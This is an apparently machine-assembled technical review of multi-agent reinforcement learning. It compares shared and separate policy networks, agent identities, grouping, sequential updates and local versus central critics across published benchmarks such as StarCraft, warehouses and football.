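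MDPGT's theorem doesn't require a concave objective, so it can cover policies that are smooth neural networks. It guarantees convergence to an approximate stationary point, with the number of samples required falling in proportion to the number of agents. But it assumes that the communication network is fixed and that every agent observes the full state. Its formula for an agent's trajectory also includes only that agent's actions, so it leaves out how teammates affect one another.

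### Whether this is still decentralised, and what agents reveal

The survey by Jiang and colleagues does not count a method as fully decentralised if agents exchange network parameters, which would exclude both policy consensus and DVDN with gradient tracking. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "fully decentralized" for agents that may exchange information with neighbours but not use one another's policies, which would still exclude policy consensus. Both methods fit the description of networked agents because they have no central trainer.

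DVDN still requires a good deal of central coordination. Something has to deliver the common reward to every agent, and each agent must know the team's size. The agents must also draw the same episodes from their replay buffers, because averaging TD errors from different moments would be meaningless. They do this by starting with the same long list of random numbers.

The amount of data agents must send depends on the version. A batch of 32 episodes with 50 steps each produces 1,600 TD errors. Gradient tracking also requires each agent to send its weights and its tracked gradient. A recurrent layer with 128 inputs and 128 units, about the size DVDN uses, has roughly 99,000 weights, so gradient tracking adds about 200,000 numbers per neighbour at each update.

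Weights and gradients also carry information about the agents. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that a team without a central controller has no single point of failure, and that exchanging learned summaries instead of raw data allows cooperation "without leaking privacy". The first claim is plausible, but they do not test the second. A neighbour that receives an agent's policy weights can run the policy and predict what the agent would do in any situation.

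Gradients can even reveal observations. In the two-agent example, agent 1 receives agent 2's first gradient, $-5.6$, and has the estimated sum, 1.4. It can calculate $x_2 = 5.6/(2 \times 1.4) = 2$, which is what agent 2 observed. A gradient from a large batch mixes many observations and is much harder to decode. If agents had individual rewards, TD errors could reveal those too. A neighbour with the same weights and access to an agent's observations and action could compute both predictions and use them to recover the reward from the TD error.

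## Where one shared policy fails and how sharing is relaxed

The charging bay is an example of a simple game in which two agents each choose between two actions and the team earns 1 only if the actions differ. With separate policies, the team can earn 1 every time, but with a shared policy that isn't given the agents' identities, it earns at most 0.5 on average.

In some tasks, a shared network can't represent the best joint policy, so more training can't raise the team's return to the best possible level. In other tasks, a shared network could represent a good policy, but training doesn't find it. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the other.

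### How the loss grows with the team

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the game to any even number $N$ of agents. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. With a shared policy, the expected reward is

$$2\,p^{N/2}(1-p)^{N/2} \le \frac{2}{2^N}.$$

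Separate policies can still earn 1. With four agents, the best shared policy earns 1/8, and each additional pair of agents divides this by four.

Part of the loss arises because the team's reward depends on which agents choose 0, so the agents aren't homogeneous. If the team earned 1 for any even split, the loss would grow much more slowly.

A shared policy can lose almost all of the achievable return even when the agents are homogeneous. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a permutation game in which $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ actions and earn 1 if all the actions differ. A shared policy does best by choosing uniformly at random, which succeeds with probability $N!/N^N$.

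| Number of agents | Kuba and colleagues' game | Any even split | All actions different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.0004 |

All three are one-step games in which every agent receives the same observation. In the warehouse, robots usually stand in different cells, and they can try again after a failure, so a shared policy would rarely lose this much.

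### When several joint behaviours are equally good

The two-agent game has two optimal joint actions, and the agents must settle on the same one. VDN can't represent this game's rewards. Fu and colleagues prove that neither can any method in which the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, whether or not the agents share weights. These methods include QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX.

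The proof first supposes that agent 1's local values favour action 1. The method must then rate the joint action (2, 1) below the best one, although both earn 1. If neither agent favours an action, the method must rate all four joint actions equally, although two earn nothing. So no such method can represent the rewards exactly. In the experiments, none of the three methods reduced the prediction error to zero.

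The theorem doesn't establish Fu and colleagues' conclusion that value decomposition fundamentally fails in this game. QMIX requires only that the total value never falls when one agent's local value rises. With all four joint actions weighted equally, two kinds of fit have the smallest possible error. One gives 1 to a good joint action and 1/3 to everything else. It predicts the rewards poorly, but agents that follow it earn 1 every time. The other gives 2/3 to both good joint actions and one bad one, and 0 to the other bad one. Both agents then favour the same action, so the team earns nothing. Agents that share one local value function can't use the first fit if the function doesn't take their identities as input, because that fit requires them to favour different actions.

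Policy-gradient methods with separate policies converge to one of the two solutions, as they do in the charging bay. Fu and colleagues argue this from a general result that noisy gradient steps escape saddle points, such as the point where each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability.

Fu and colleagues let the agents choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices, so that the team can learn all the solutions at once. In the permutation game with four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. Agents that chose in turn learned to use all 24, while agents with separate, independent policies settled on one. Choosing in turn would also make a shared policy work, since every agent could follow the same rule of picking an action that nobody has taken yet. But the agents must then tell one another their actions at every step, even after training, and Fu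 and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slower, particularly in large teams.

#### A bridge, battles and football

Fu and colleagues also built a grid game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a bridge and have to change places. Only one can cross at a time, so the other must step aside. The best possible score is −0.48. Separate policies and a shared policy with agent indication both reached it, while a shared policy without agent indication scored −0.64. QMIX scored −1.18 and QPLEX scored −1.48.

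In StarCraft, adding agents' identities to a shared policy raised the win rate on nine of ten maps, while separate policies beat plain sharing on only three. On a map where five soldiers fight six, plain sharing won 35.3 per cent of battles, separate policies 44.4 per cent and sharing with identities 89.1 per cent. On MMM2, where the team of ten has three types of unit, separate policies won only 13.0 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for plain sharing and 90.6 per cent for sharing with identities. In football, however, separate policies clearly beat sharing with identities in three of six scenarios, such as an easy counter-attack (92.4 against 79.5 per cent), and clearly lost only at corner kicks.

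The gap between 44.4 and 89.1 per cent must come from training, because separate policies can express anything that a shared policy with identities can. Each separate network learns from one soldier's experience, while the shared network learns from all five.

### Exploration in a shared Q-network

Training can also go wrong when agents share a network. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose edges wrap around. At every step, each agent cooperates or defects, plays the same action against all four neighbours, and receives the average of its four payoffs. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets $1 + D$ and the cooperator gets $-D$, with $D$ between 0.10 and 0.40.

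Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by $D$, whatever its neighbour does, and raises the neighbour's payoff by $1 + D$. The pair's total always rises by 1, so this is another version of the contribution game.

The agents share one Q-network, whose input is the last action of the agent and of each neighbour. An agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more random. The temperature falls over 95,000 training steps. Learning then stops, and Weng and Lee measure cooperation over another 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.1. They run every setting with 30 random seeds.

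Cooperation declined steadily as either $D$ or the temperature early in training rose. With more exploration, the predicted values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together but stayed bounded. The network had converged, but to a policy with little cooperation. The same decline occurred with larger networks, other optimisers and grids of up to 2,500 agents.

#### The test with ten groups

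To test whether sharing was the cause, Weng and Lee divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each amount of exploration, they found the largest $D$ at which cooperation stayed above a threshold. This value fell steadily as exploration increased when all the agents shared one network, but with ten networks it fell at first and then partly recovered.

Weng and Lee say that grouping "consistently alleviates collapse", but they used a threshold of 55 per cent cooperation for the single network and only 15 per cent for the groups, which cooperated much less to begin with. They argue that the trends are still comparable. Even so, the thresholds don't show that ten networks produced more cooperation than one at any level of exploration.

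A more informative test added the current temperature and the progress of training to each agent's input. With both signals, cooperation stayed stable and rose slightly as exploration increased, although all agents still shared one network. Either signal alone helped only over part of the exploration range. This suggests that the network had lacked information about how the behaviour of each agent's neighbours was changing.

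Weng and Lee prefer the explanation that the network receives conflicting signals from agents at different stages of learning. But all the agents use the same weights and the same temperature, so they are always at the same stage. Old experience can't contribute much either, because 900 agents fill the 90,000-transition replay buffer in 100 steps.

Individual rewards could also explain the fall in cooperation. Cooperating always lowers an agent's immediate reward by $D$, so it raises the agent's return only if the neighbours respond by cooperating more later. The more randomly they act, the less they respond. Weng and Lee rule out incentives as the cause because cooperation fell even when the payoffs stayed fixed, but exploration can change which behaviour earns more under fixed payoffs. Retraining with the neighbours' payoffs included in each agent's reward would help to separate the two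 explanations.

### Phases of coordination with shared weights and identities

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses a shared Q-network but adds each agent's identity to its input. All agents on a square grid must reach a single goal. Each agent loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 on arrival. The study covers 19 combinations of grid size (8 to 32 cells per side) and density (3 to 50 per cent of cells occupied), with teams of 2 to 288 agents. Each combination ran for up to 1,500 episodes with 50 random seeds.

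The study measures success as the share of evaluation episodes in which every agent reaches the goal, and stability by how little the TD error varies. It describes three regimes:

- On small grids with few agents, success and stability were both high. With 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid, the agents soon learned to arrive at about the same time.
- In a fragile region, coordination repeatedly formed and broke down, as it did with 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid.
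- On larger or more crowded grids, the agents jammed and success was close to zero.

The boundaries are less sharp than the term "phase" implies. The study sets its thresholds at the 60th percentile of its results, so a different selection of grids would move them. The measure of success also becomes stricter as teams grow, because every agent must arrive. If each agent arrived with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a team of two would succeed 98 per cent of the time and a team of 256 only 8 per cent. Episodes end once the team's total reward reaches 0.8 per agent. If that rule also applied in evaluation, it could stop a large team before its last members arrived.

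Without the identities, success and stability hardly changed with density, and the three regimes disappeared. This test used 25 seeds and only the two smaller grid sizes. The variation in the TD error stayed low, but the gradients were often several times as large as with identities. The study concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift in what each agent experiences, and that this drift vanishes without identities.

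That conclusion does not follow, because differences between agents are separate from changes over time. Every update changes how an agent's teammates behave, whether or not the agents have identities. The test does suggest that identities affect how agents coordinate, even when they all have the same task.

### Telling the agents apart

Agent indication removes the limit on what a shared policy can represent. Terry and colleagues prove this by attaching an agent's number $i$ to each of its observations $o$. No two agents can then have the same input, so a single policy can reproduce any collection of separate ones:

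$$\pi\big(a \mid (o, i)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid o).$$

In the charging bay, the shared policy can now contain the rule "robot 1 leaves, robot 2 waits", and the team earns 1. Terry and colleagues also allow agents with different numbers of actions. The network has as many outputs as the largest action set requires, and an agent with fewer actions ignores the outputs it doesn't need.

The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists if the network is flexible enough. They present it as proof that agent indication allows convergence to optimal policies, but it does not show that a learning algorithm will find such a policy.

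#### Why identities may not be enough

Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, tested this in a task where each agent has a colour that it can't see and must go to the landmark of that colour. Separate networks learned this easily, because each had only one destination to learn. A shared network given each agent's identity had all the information it needed, but with ten agents its performance dropped sharply at just three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours didn't solve the problem, so Christianos and colleagues suspect that the agents interfere with one another's learning.

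For example, let $w + u_i$ be robot $i$'s preference for going over waiting, where all robots share $w$ and $u_i$ depends on the robot's identity. Nine robots should go and the tenth should wait. Suppose each robot's first gradient moves $w$ and its own $u_i$ by one unit towards its correct action. Then $w$ rises by $9 - 1 = 8$, and the tenth robot's preference for going rises by $8 - 1 = 7$, although it should wait. It can recover only once the other robots' gradients have become small.

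This would make unequal groups harder to train, and the results are consistent with that. With 30 agents in five colours, a shared network with identities scored −547 when the groups were equal and −722 when they ranged from 2 to 15 agents. Using one network per colour scored −372 with equal groups and −379 with unequal ones.

Agent identities also seem to help less in large or mixed teams. In *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adding identities improved results in StarCraft battles with five and eight soldiers. With 27 soldiers, or with the mixed team on the MMM2 map, identities did not improve results and even slowed training.

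### One network for each group

Christianos and colleagues' remedy is selective parameter sharing, in which only similar agents share a network. To find similar agents, the method first lets all agents act at random. An encoder network then turns each agent's identity into a short list of numbers, and a decoder network uses this list with the agent's observation and action to predict the agent's next observation and reward. Because the decoder already has the observation and action, the list helps only by describing how the agent differs from others. A standard clustering algorithm groups agents with similar lists, and each group trains its own policy.

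The table shows the highest returns in evaluation, summed over all agents.

| Task | Separate networks | One network per group | One network | One network with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks, 30 agents, five types with different sensors | −398 | −374 | −1423 | −948 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots, two types | 0.33 | 32.27 | 1.03 | 21.30 |
| Foraging, 12 agents, three types | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
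| StarCraft map MMM2, 10 units, three types | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

The case for sharing is clearest in the warehouse. A robot earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf of its own colour, which rarely happens by chance, so a robot that learns alone has almost nothing to learn from. When the eight robots of one colour share a policy, it learns from all their successes. But a policy shared across colours fails if it isn't given the robots' identities, because the robots can't tell which shelves to deliver.

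Grouping also saves computation. In a task with 200 agents of four types, the method trained four networks, whereas running 200 separate networks required too much computation. Using too few groups lowered the returns, but using too many did little harm.

However, grouping doesn't help in the charging bay. The two robots are identical, so the method puts them in one group, and their shared policy still earns 0.5. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate identical agents that need different roles. It can also miss differences that appear only later in a task, since it forms the groups from random behaviour. Adding identities within each group would restore the missing solutions but cause some interference.

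Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) describe one intermediate design in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each type of agent uses its own region of a common network, which allows more varied behaviour without additional weights to train.

### Separate output layers

Another compromise is for agents to share all layers of the policy network except the last. The shared layers turn an observation into a list of features $h(o)$, and agent $i$ uses its own weights $W_i$ to turn these into action probabilities. In the charging bay, both robots have the same features, but $W_1$ can make leaving more likely and $W_2$ can make waiting more likely, so the team can earn 1. Separate output layers also allow agents to have different sets of actions. With 64 features and five actions, a separate output layer adds only 325 weights per agent.

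Separate output layers can't guarantee different features. If the shared layers are too small, or one group of agents dominates their training, they may discard a detail that only a few agents need. Each output layer also learns from only one agent's experience, which loses part of the benefit of sharing.

In *FP3O*, Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) compared partial sharing, where agents have separate output layers, with full sharing and with separate networks. On a simulated cheetah whose joints were divided among six agents, MAPPO scored 3,171 with full sharing, 4,433 with partial sharing and 4,104 with separate networks. But partial sharing did worst on a StarCraft map where six units fight eight, with a win rate of 15.6 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent for full sharing and 43.8 per cent for separate networks.

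### Separate policies, updated in turn

Fully separate policies can behave differently in any way, but their updates can conflict. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if they choose differently, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1.

Suppose each agent currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7, so the team earns $2 \times 0.42 - 0.09 = 0.75$ on average. If one agent keeps this policy, the team earns an average of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ when the other chooses 0 and $2 \times 0.7 - 0.3 = 1.1$ when it chooses 1. If both switch to 1 at the same time, the team earns −1, the worst possible result. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 then responds to the new policy, agent 2 chooses 0 and the team earns 2.

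HARL, the family of algorithms that Zhong and colleagues develop from the work of Kuba and colleagues, updates agents one after another in this way. It relies on a simple identity. With two agents,

$$A(s, a_1, a_2) = \big[Q(s, a_1) - V(s)\big] + \big[Q(s, a_1, a_2) - Q(s, a_1)\big],$$

where $Q(s, a_1)$ is the expected team return given agent 1's action, averaged over agent 2's. The first bracket is agent 1's contribution. The second is what agent 2 adds once agent 1's action is known. With more agents, each adds another bracket.

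In practice, the trainer doesn't have to estimate each bracket. It computes one advantage for the joint action and updates the agents in random order. When it reaches agent $m$, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio

$$\prod_{j<m} \frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j \mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j \mid s)},$$

which gives more weight to recorded actions that the earlier agents have since made more likely. Agent $m$ therefore learns how to respond to their new policies.

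Kuba and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure never lowers the team return and that every policy it can approach in the long run is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes a common reward, full observation of the state, exact advantages, and policies that give every action at least some small probability. The practical algorithms approximate these conditions.

But two robots that each toss a fair coin in the charging bay are already in equilibrium, so separate policies can satisfy the theorem and still earn only the same return as the best shared policy. Noise in the data would normally move them away from this equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

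The method also loses the practical advantages of sharing. The trainer has to store a separate network for each agent, train it only on that agent's experience, and update the networks one at a time. Zhong and colleagues report that the extra computation is not a concern. In their tests on six benchmarks, HARL generally beat the corresponding simultaneous methods where the agents differed, and its lead grew as the agents differed more. In StarCraft, where most agents are alike, it did about as well as those methods or better.

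In an ablation on two robot-control tasks, one with two agents and one with six, Kuba and colleagues switched parameter sharing back on. Training became more erratic and produced worse policies, especially with six agents. They see this as support for their result about exponential losses. But sharing also breaks the update procedure, because updating agent 1 changes the common weights and therefore changes agent 2's policy before its turn.

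### FP3O and any degree of sharing

Feng and colleagues designed FP3O to keep the guarantee of improvement whether agents share all, some or none of their weights. The method divides the team's advantage for each joint action into one part per agent, for example equally. An iteration then has two steps:

1. The trainer improves all policies in parallel, each on its own part of the advantage and without regard to the others' changes.
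2. It improves all policies again, this time taking into account how the others changed in the first step.

If agents share weights, the trainer maximises the average of their objectives rather than each one separately. Another condition prevents the second step from undoing the progress of the first. Feng and colleagues prove that the team return can't fall from one iteration to the next under any form of sharing. Like Kuba and colleagues, they assume a common reward and full observation.

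The implemented algorithm relies on approximations. It replaces changing policies with those from the end of the first step, limits updates by clipping, as PPO does, and skips the second step if a simplified version of the condition fails.

Here are some of their results for MAPPO and FP3O. They are average rewards for the robot tasks and win rates in per cent for the StarCraft maps. "Partial" means separate output layers.

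| Task | MAPPO, full sharing | MAPPO, partial | MAPPO, none | FP3O, full sharing | FP3O, partial | FP3O, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, two agents | 1684 | 2749 | 2303 | 2517 | 3132 | 3562 |
| Cheetah, six agents | 3171 | 4433 | 4104 | 4128 | 4879 | 4793 |
| Swimmer, eight agents | 409 | 366 | 303 | 419 | 403 | 379 |
| StarCraft, five against six | 81.3 | 87.5 | 62.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
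| StarCraft, six against eight | 87.5 | 15.6 | 43.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 87.5 |

In the robot tasks, FP3O beat the other methods in 15 of the 18 comparisons in Feng and colleagues' table, although they say it did so in every task under every form of sharing. Its scores also varied less than theirs with the form of sharing, most visibly in the battle of six against eight. HAPPO, the PPO version of HARL, did worse when its agents shared weights. In the battle of five against six, its win rate was 68.8 per cent with separate networks and 18.8 per cent with full sharing.

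The best form of sharing still varied with the task. For both methods, full sharing was the best form on the swimmer, whose agents control similar segments of one long body, and the worst on the walker and the cheetah.

A guarantee of improvement doesn't expand the set of policies the network can represent, so fully shared FP3O without identities would still earn at most 0.5 in the charging bay.

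### When to share

| Condition | Effect of one shared policy | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents, always in different local states, that see everything except who is who | No loss in the best possible return | Nothing needed |
| Agents in the same situation must act differently | Hinders: at most 0.5 with two agents, and almost nothing in the permutation game with ten | Agent indication, separate output layers, or choosing in turn; grouping by type doesn't help |
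| Similar agents that are rarely rewarded | Helps, because the agents pool their few successes | Sharing within each type |
| Agents with different goals that their observations don't reveal | Hinders; with identities, agents may still interfere with one another | One network per group, or separate networks if rewards are frequent |
| Very many agents of a few types | Helps with storage and speed, but one network may serve small groups badly | One network per group |
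| Agents with different sets of actions | Impossible without changes to the network | Unused outputs, separate output layers or separate policies |
| Agents updated in turn, as in HARL | Hinders, because each update changes policies whose turn hasn't come | Separate policies, or FP3O |
| Own rewards that conflict with the team's | Doesn't remove the conflict; the effect of sharing is unclear in Weng and Lee's experiments | Including the teammates' rewards |

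## Comparisons with independent and centrally trained learners

Two learning methods usually differ in several ways. Independent PPO and QMIX, for example, use different learning rules, train on different information and reuse different amounts of old data, but the standard implementations of both share weights between agents. The gap between their scores therefore cannot be used to measure the effect of sharing. Comparisons are more useful when they keep the algorithm fixed and change only whether agents share weights or what the critic receives as input.

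### The same algorithm with shared and separate weights

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with two to ten agents, once with shared and once with separate weights, using five random seeds each time. The algorithms were independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX, MADDPG, COMA, and versions of PPO and A2C with local and central critics. (A2C is an older actor-critic method that uses each batch of experience only once.)

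Sharing weights raised the average return across all algorithms in every environment except the matrix games, but Papoudakis and colleagues say these average gains don't look statistically significant. Sharing made a large difference to some algorithms, most clearly in a simulated warehouse where robots see only the adjacent cells and the team earns a reward only when a robot delivers a requested shelf. Five of the nine algorithms delivered almost nothing there with or without sharing, which makes the average difference smaller. The table compares the other four algorithms' scores with separate and shared weights.

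| Warehouse | PPO, local critic | PPO, central critic | A2C, local critic | A2C, central critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 cells, two robots | 8.7 → 20.2 | 17.5 → 21.2 | 5.6 → 8.2 | 6.2 → 8.4 |
| 11 × 11 cells, four robots | 14.1 → 31.8 | 38.7 → 49.4 | 18.0 → 26.3 | 31.6 → 32.5 |
| 11 × 20 cells, four robots | 5.8 → 19.8 | 13.8 → 27.0 | 3.1 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 10.3 |

Papoudakis and colleagues link the benefit of sharing to sparse rewards, which they associate with larger grids and fewer agents. The warehouse results support the link with larger grids, since all four algorithms had their largest proportional gains in the larger warehouse. They don't clearly support the link with fewer agents, since PPO with a local critic improved by a factor of about 2.3 with both two and four robots. Fewer robots make deliveries rarer, but they also provide less pooled experience for training the shared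 network.

Sharing also made the central critic less important. Switching from a local to a central critic multiplied PPO's score by 2.0 to 2.7 with separate weights, depending on the warehouse, but by only 1.05 to 1.55 with shared weights. A2C shows the same pattern more weakly. The exact ratios are uncertain because the runs varied a lot, but sharing seems to provide some of the benefit of a central critic. Sharing can't show a robot what lies outside its view, so the benefit most likely comes from the robots learning from more data.

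The matrix games were the exception. In one of them, two agents choose among three actions 25 times per episode. They earn 10 if one picks the first action and the other the third, but lose 25 if both pick the first or both pick the third. They earn 2 if both pick the second, and nothing for any other combination. The best return is 250, and always choosing the second action gives 50. The reported means and spreads imply that seven of the 45 runs with separate weights found the best solution, compared with none of the 45 runs with shared weights. As in the charging bay, the best solution requires the two agents to act differently. The shared networks received the agents' identities, so they could have represented this solution, but training didn't find it.

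#### StarCraft and the size of the batch

Yu and colleagues turned off parameter sharing in MAPPO, the version of PPO with a central critic, on ten StarCraft maps. The table gives median win rates over six seeds for six of those maps.

| Battle | Agents | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (equal armies, two unit types) | 5 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Five against six | 5 | 44.4 | 89.1 |
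| Six against eight | 6 | 11.4 | 88.3 |
| Corridor (six against 24) | 6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Ten against eleven | 10 | 78.4 | 96.9 |
| MMM2 (three unit types) | 10 | 13.0 | 90.6 |

Sharing parameters outperformed separate weights on all ten maps, slightly on the easy ones and by up to 78 percentage points on the hard ones. But the units' observations included their identities, so the comparison is between separate weights and sharing with agent indication. Fu and colleagues' tests without identities showed that sharing helped on the five-against-six map only when combined with identities, whereas on MMM2 sharing alone was enough.

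Turning off parameter sharing also shrinks the batch used for each update. On MMM2, each separate network is trained on a tenth of the data that the shared network gets from the same battles. Because MAPPO performs poorly below a critical batch size, the smaller batches could explain part of the gap. One could test this by collecting ten times as many battles before each update of the separate networks.

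The scores for separate weights also vary between implementations. In the battle of six against eight, MAPPO with separate weights won almost four times as often in Feng and colleagues' experiments as in Yu and colleagues' ablation, although the two groups got nearly the same result with shared weights.

### Sharing experience instead of weights

Shared experience actor-critic (SEAC) gives separate networks the same data that a shared network would have. Each agent keeps its own policy and critic but trains them on its teammates' experience as well as its own. Since agent $k$ chose its actions using its own policy, agent $i$ weights each of them by

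$$\frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)}.$$

If $k$ turned left with a probability of 0.2 and $i$ would have done so with a probability of 0.5, the example counts 2.5 times in $i$'s policy update. This corrects for $i$ making that choice more often.

Comparing SEAC with ordinary separate learners measures the benefit of the additional data, and comparing it with a shared network measures how much performance agents lose by having identical policies. In the original tests, on tasks with sparse rewards, SEAC learned faster than both. This suggests that pooled experience provides much of the benefit of sharing, and that agents can do better still if their policies are free to differ. But SEAC isn't a decentralised method, because in training every agent needs its teammates' observations, actions and rewards, and the probabilities with which they chose those actions. It also takes more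 computation, since each of $N$ networks processes the experience of all $N$ agents.

### Local and central critics

Yu and colleagues also compared independent PPO, MAPPO and QMIX on 23 StarCraft maps, with six seeds each. Agents shared weights under all three methods, so comparing independent PPO with MAPPO isolates the effect of the critic's input fairly well. On 22 of the maps, the median win rates of independent PPO and the better version of MAPPO differed by at most four percentage points. The following table shows results for some of the harder maps.

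| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five against six | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| Six against eight | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| Corridor | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| 27 against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |

The exception is the largest team, with 27 agents, where the central critic gained 24 points. Results for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, also suggest that a central critic matters more in larger teams. MAPPO's critic also receives the player's own cards as input. With two players, independent PPO scored 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89, out of a possible 25. MAPPO then led by 0.52 points with three players, 1.05 with four and 2.29 with five. These are averages over at least three seeds, and each method trained for up to ten billion steps.

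One would expect such a trend if the local critic's problem is limited observation. In StarCraft, a unit's own observation accounts for less of what determines the common return as the team grows. Sharing weights doesn't change that, because each copy of the critic still receives only its own unit's observation.

A central critic's performance also depends on its inputs. When Yu and colleagues gave it all the agents' observations joined into one long list, it did badly, particularly on maps with many agents. The simulator's summary of the battle worked better but left out details about individual units, which hurt performance on the harder maps. The best results came from combining this summary with the observation of the agent whose return the critic was predicting.

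The two versions of PPO performed almost equally in Yu and colleagues' tests, but not in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark. On the map 3s5z, where each side has eight units, Yu and colleagues found that independent PPO and MAPPO both won 96.9 per cent of battles after at most ten million steps. In Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark, independent PPO reached a return of 13.4 on this map and MAPPO 20.4, although both methods shared weights between agents and trained for 40 million steps. So the measured benefit of a central critic depends a good deal on how well each version is implemented and tuned.

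In six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 per cent of games and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. Each player already observed the full state of the game, so MAPPO's critic had no additional information. The gap must come from other differences between the algorithms, such as their learning rules or settings, and QMIX's low scores aren't evidence that central information is useless.

### Learners that may not share anything

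I2Q, a strictly decentralised form of Q-learning, addresses the problem that an agent's environment seems to shift when its teammates learn. It has each agent assume that its teammates will respond in the best possible way to whatever it does. If $\pi^*_{-i}(s, a_i)$ is that best response, the agent learns as though the transition probabilities were

$$P^*_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = P\big(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi^*_{-i}(s, a_i)\big).$$

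These stay fixed while the teammates learn. In a deterministic environment, the agent can estimate the corresponding values from its own experience by learning which next states are worth reaching.

Assuming that a teammate will respond in the best way helps in the Climb Game, where both local and central critics led agents into a poor solution. If agent 2 always responded in the best way, agent 1 would earn 11 from $u_1$, 7 from $u_2$ and 6 from $u_3$. Agents that used these values would both choose $u_1$, and the team would earn 11. But the same assumption doesn't help in the charging bay. Leaving and waiting are each worth 1 if the other robot does the opposite, so both robots are indifferent and may still choose the same action.

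The natural baseline for I2Q is independent Q-learning with separate weights. If a baseline for a team of ten shared weights, its network would learn from ten times as much experience as each of I2Q's, so a loss for I2Q could come from its learning rule or from having less experience per network. The tests of DVDN address this by comparing the version without aligned weights to VDN with separate weights, and the version with aligned weights to VDN with shared weights. DNA-MARL came close to a central learner that had both shared parameters and a central critic, so its small remaining deficit could come from either.

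### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*AssemblyGrid v1* (Bahrpeyma, Heik and Reichelt, 2026) compares independent PPO, MAPPO and QMIX, each trained for the same number of steps, on larger teams of 20 to 48 robot arms. The arms work in a simulated factory, where they pass parts to their neighbours and assemble products. Each arm observes itself and at most eight neighbours. In the Flow scenarios, each operation needs only one arm. In the Coalition scenarios, two to four arms must agree on the same operation, and the Concurrency scenarios reward working on several operations at once.

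The table shows the average number of products delivered in 400 steps. Each learner trained for about 1.5 million steps with ten seeds per scenario, and the researchers then tested it on 50 new production problems. The last column gives the results for a hand-written rule that uses only local information.

| Scenario | Robots | QMIX | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
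| Flow, easy | 20 | 0.18 | 21.85 | 22.98 | 21.28 |
| Flow, medium | 30 | 0.00 | 26.87 | 28.78 | 27.68 |
| Flow, hard | 48 | 0.14 | 15.23 | 36.04 | 38.20 |
| Coalition, easy | 30 | 0.03 | 3.44 | 16.09 | 17.68 |
| Coalition, medium | 30 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 11.21 | 14.86 |
| Coalition, hard | 48 | 0.00 | 2.11 | 3.79 | 3.86 |
| Concurrency, easy | 30 | 0.00 | 7.08 | 10.67 | 10.06 |
| Concurrency, medium | 30 | 0.00 | 4.45 | 14.54 | 17.74 |
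| Concurrency, hard | 48 | 0.00 | 1.04 | 6.89 | 18.50 |

Independent PPO and MAPPO did almost equally well when robots could work alone and the recipes were short. MAPPO was far ahead in most of the other scenarios. In the hard Concurrency scenario, the local rule delivered more than twice as many products as MAPPO and about 18 times as many as independent PPO, so the robots' limited view doesn't prevent good performance. The learners fell short because they didn't find such a policy, and a critic that sees the whole factory evidently made the search easier.

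Bahrpeyma and colleagues don't rank the algorithms, because they ran each one with a single fixed configuration. QMIX clearly failed to train properly. Its TD loss grew more than tenfold in 70 of its 90 runs, and 84 runs delivered nothing in the final test. The comparison with QMIX is therefore unfair, even though the methods had equal training time.

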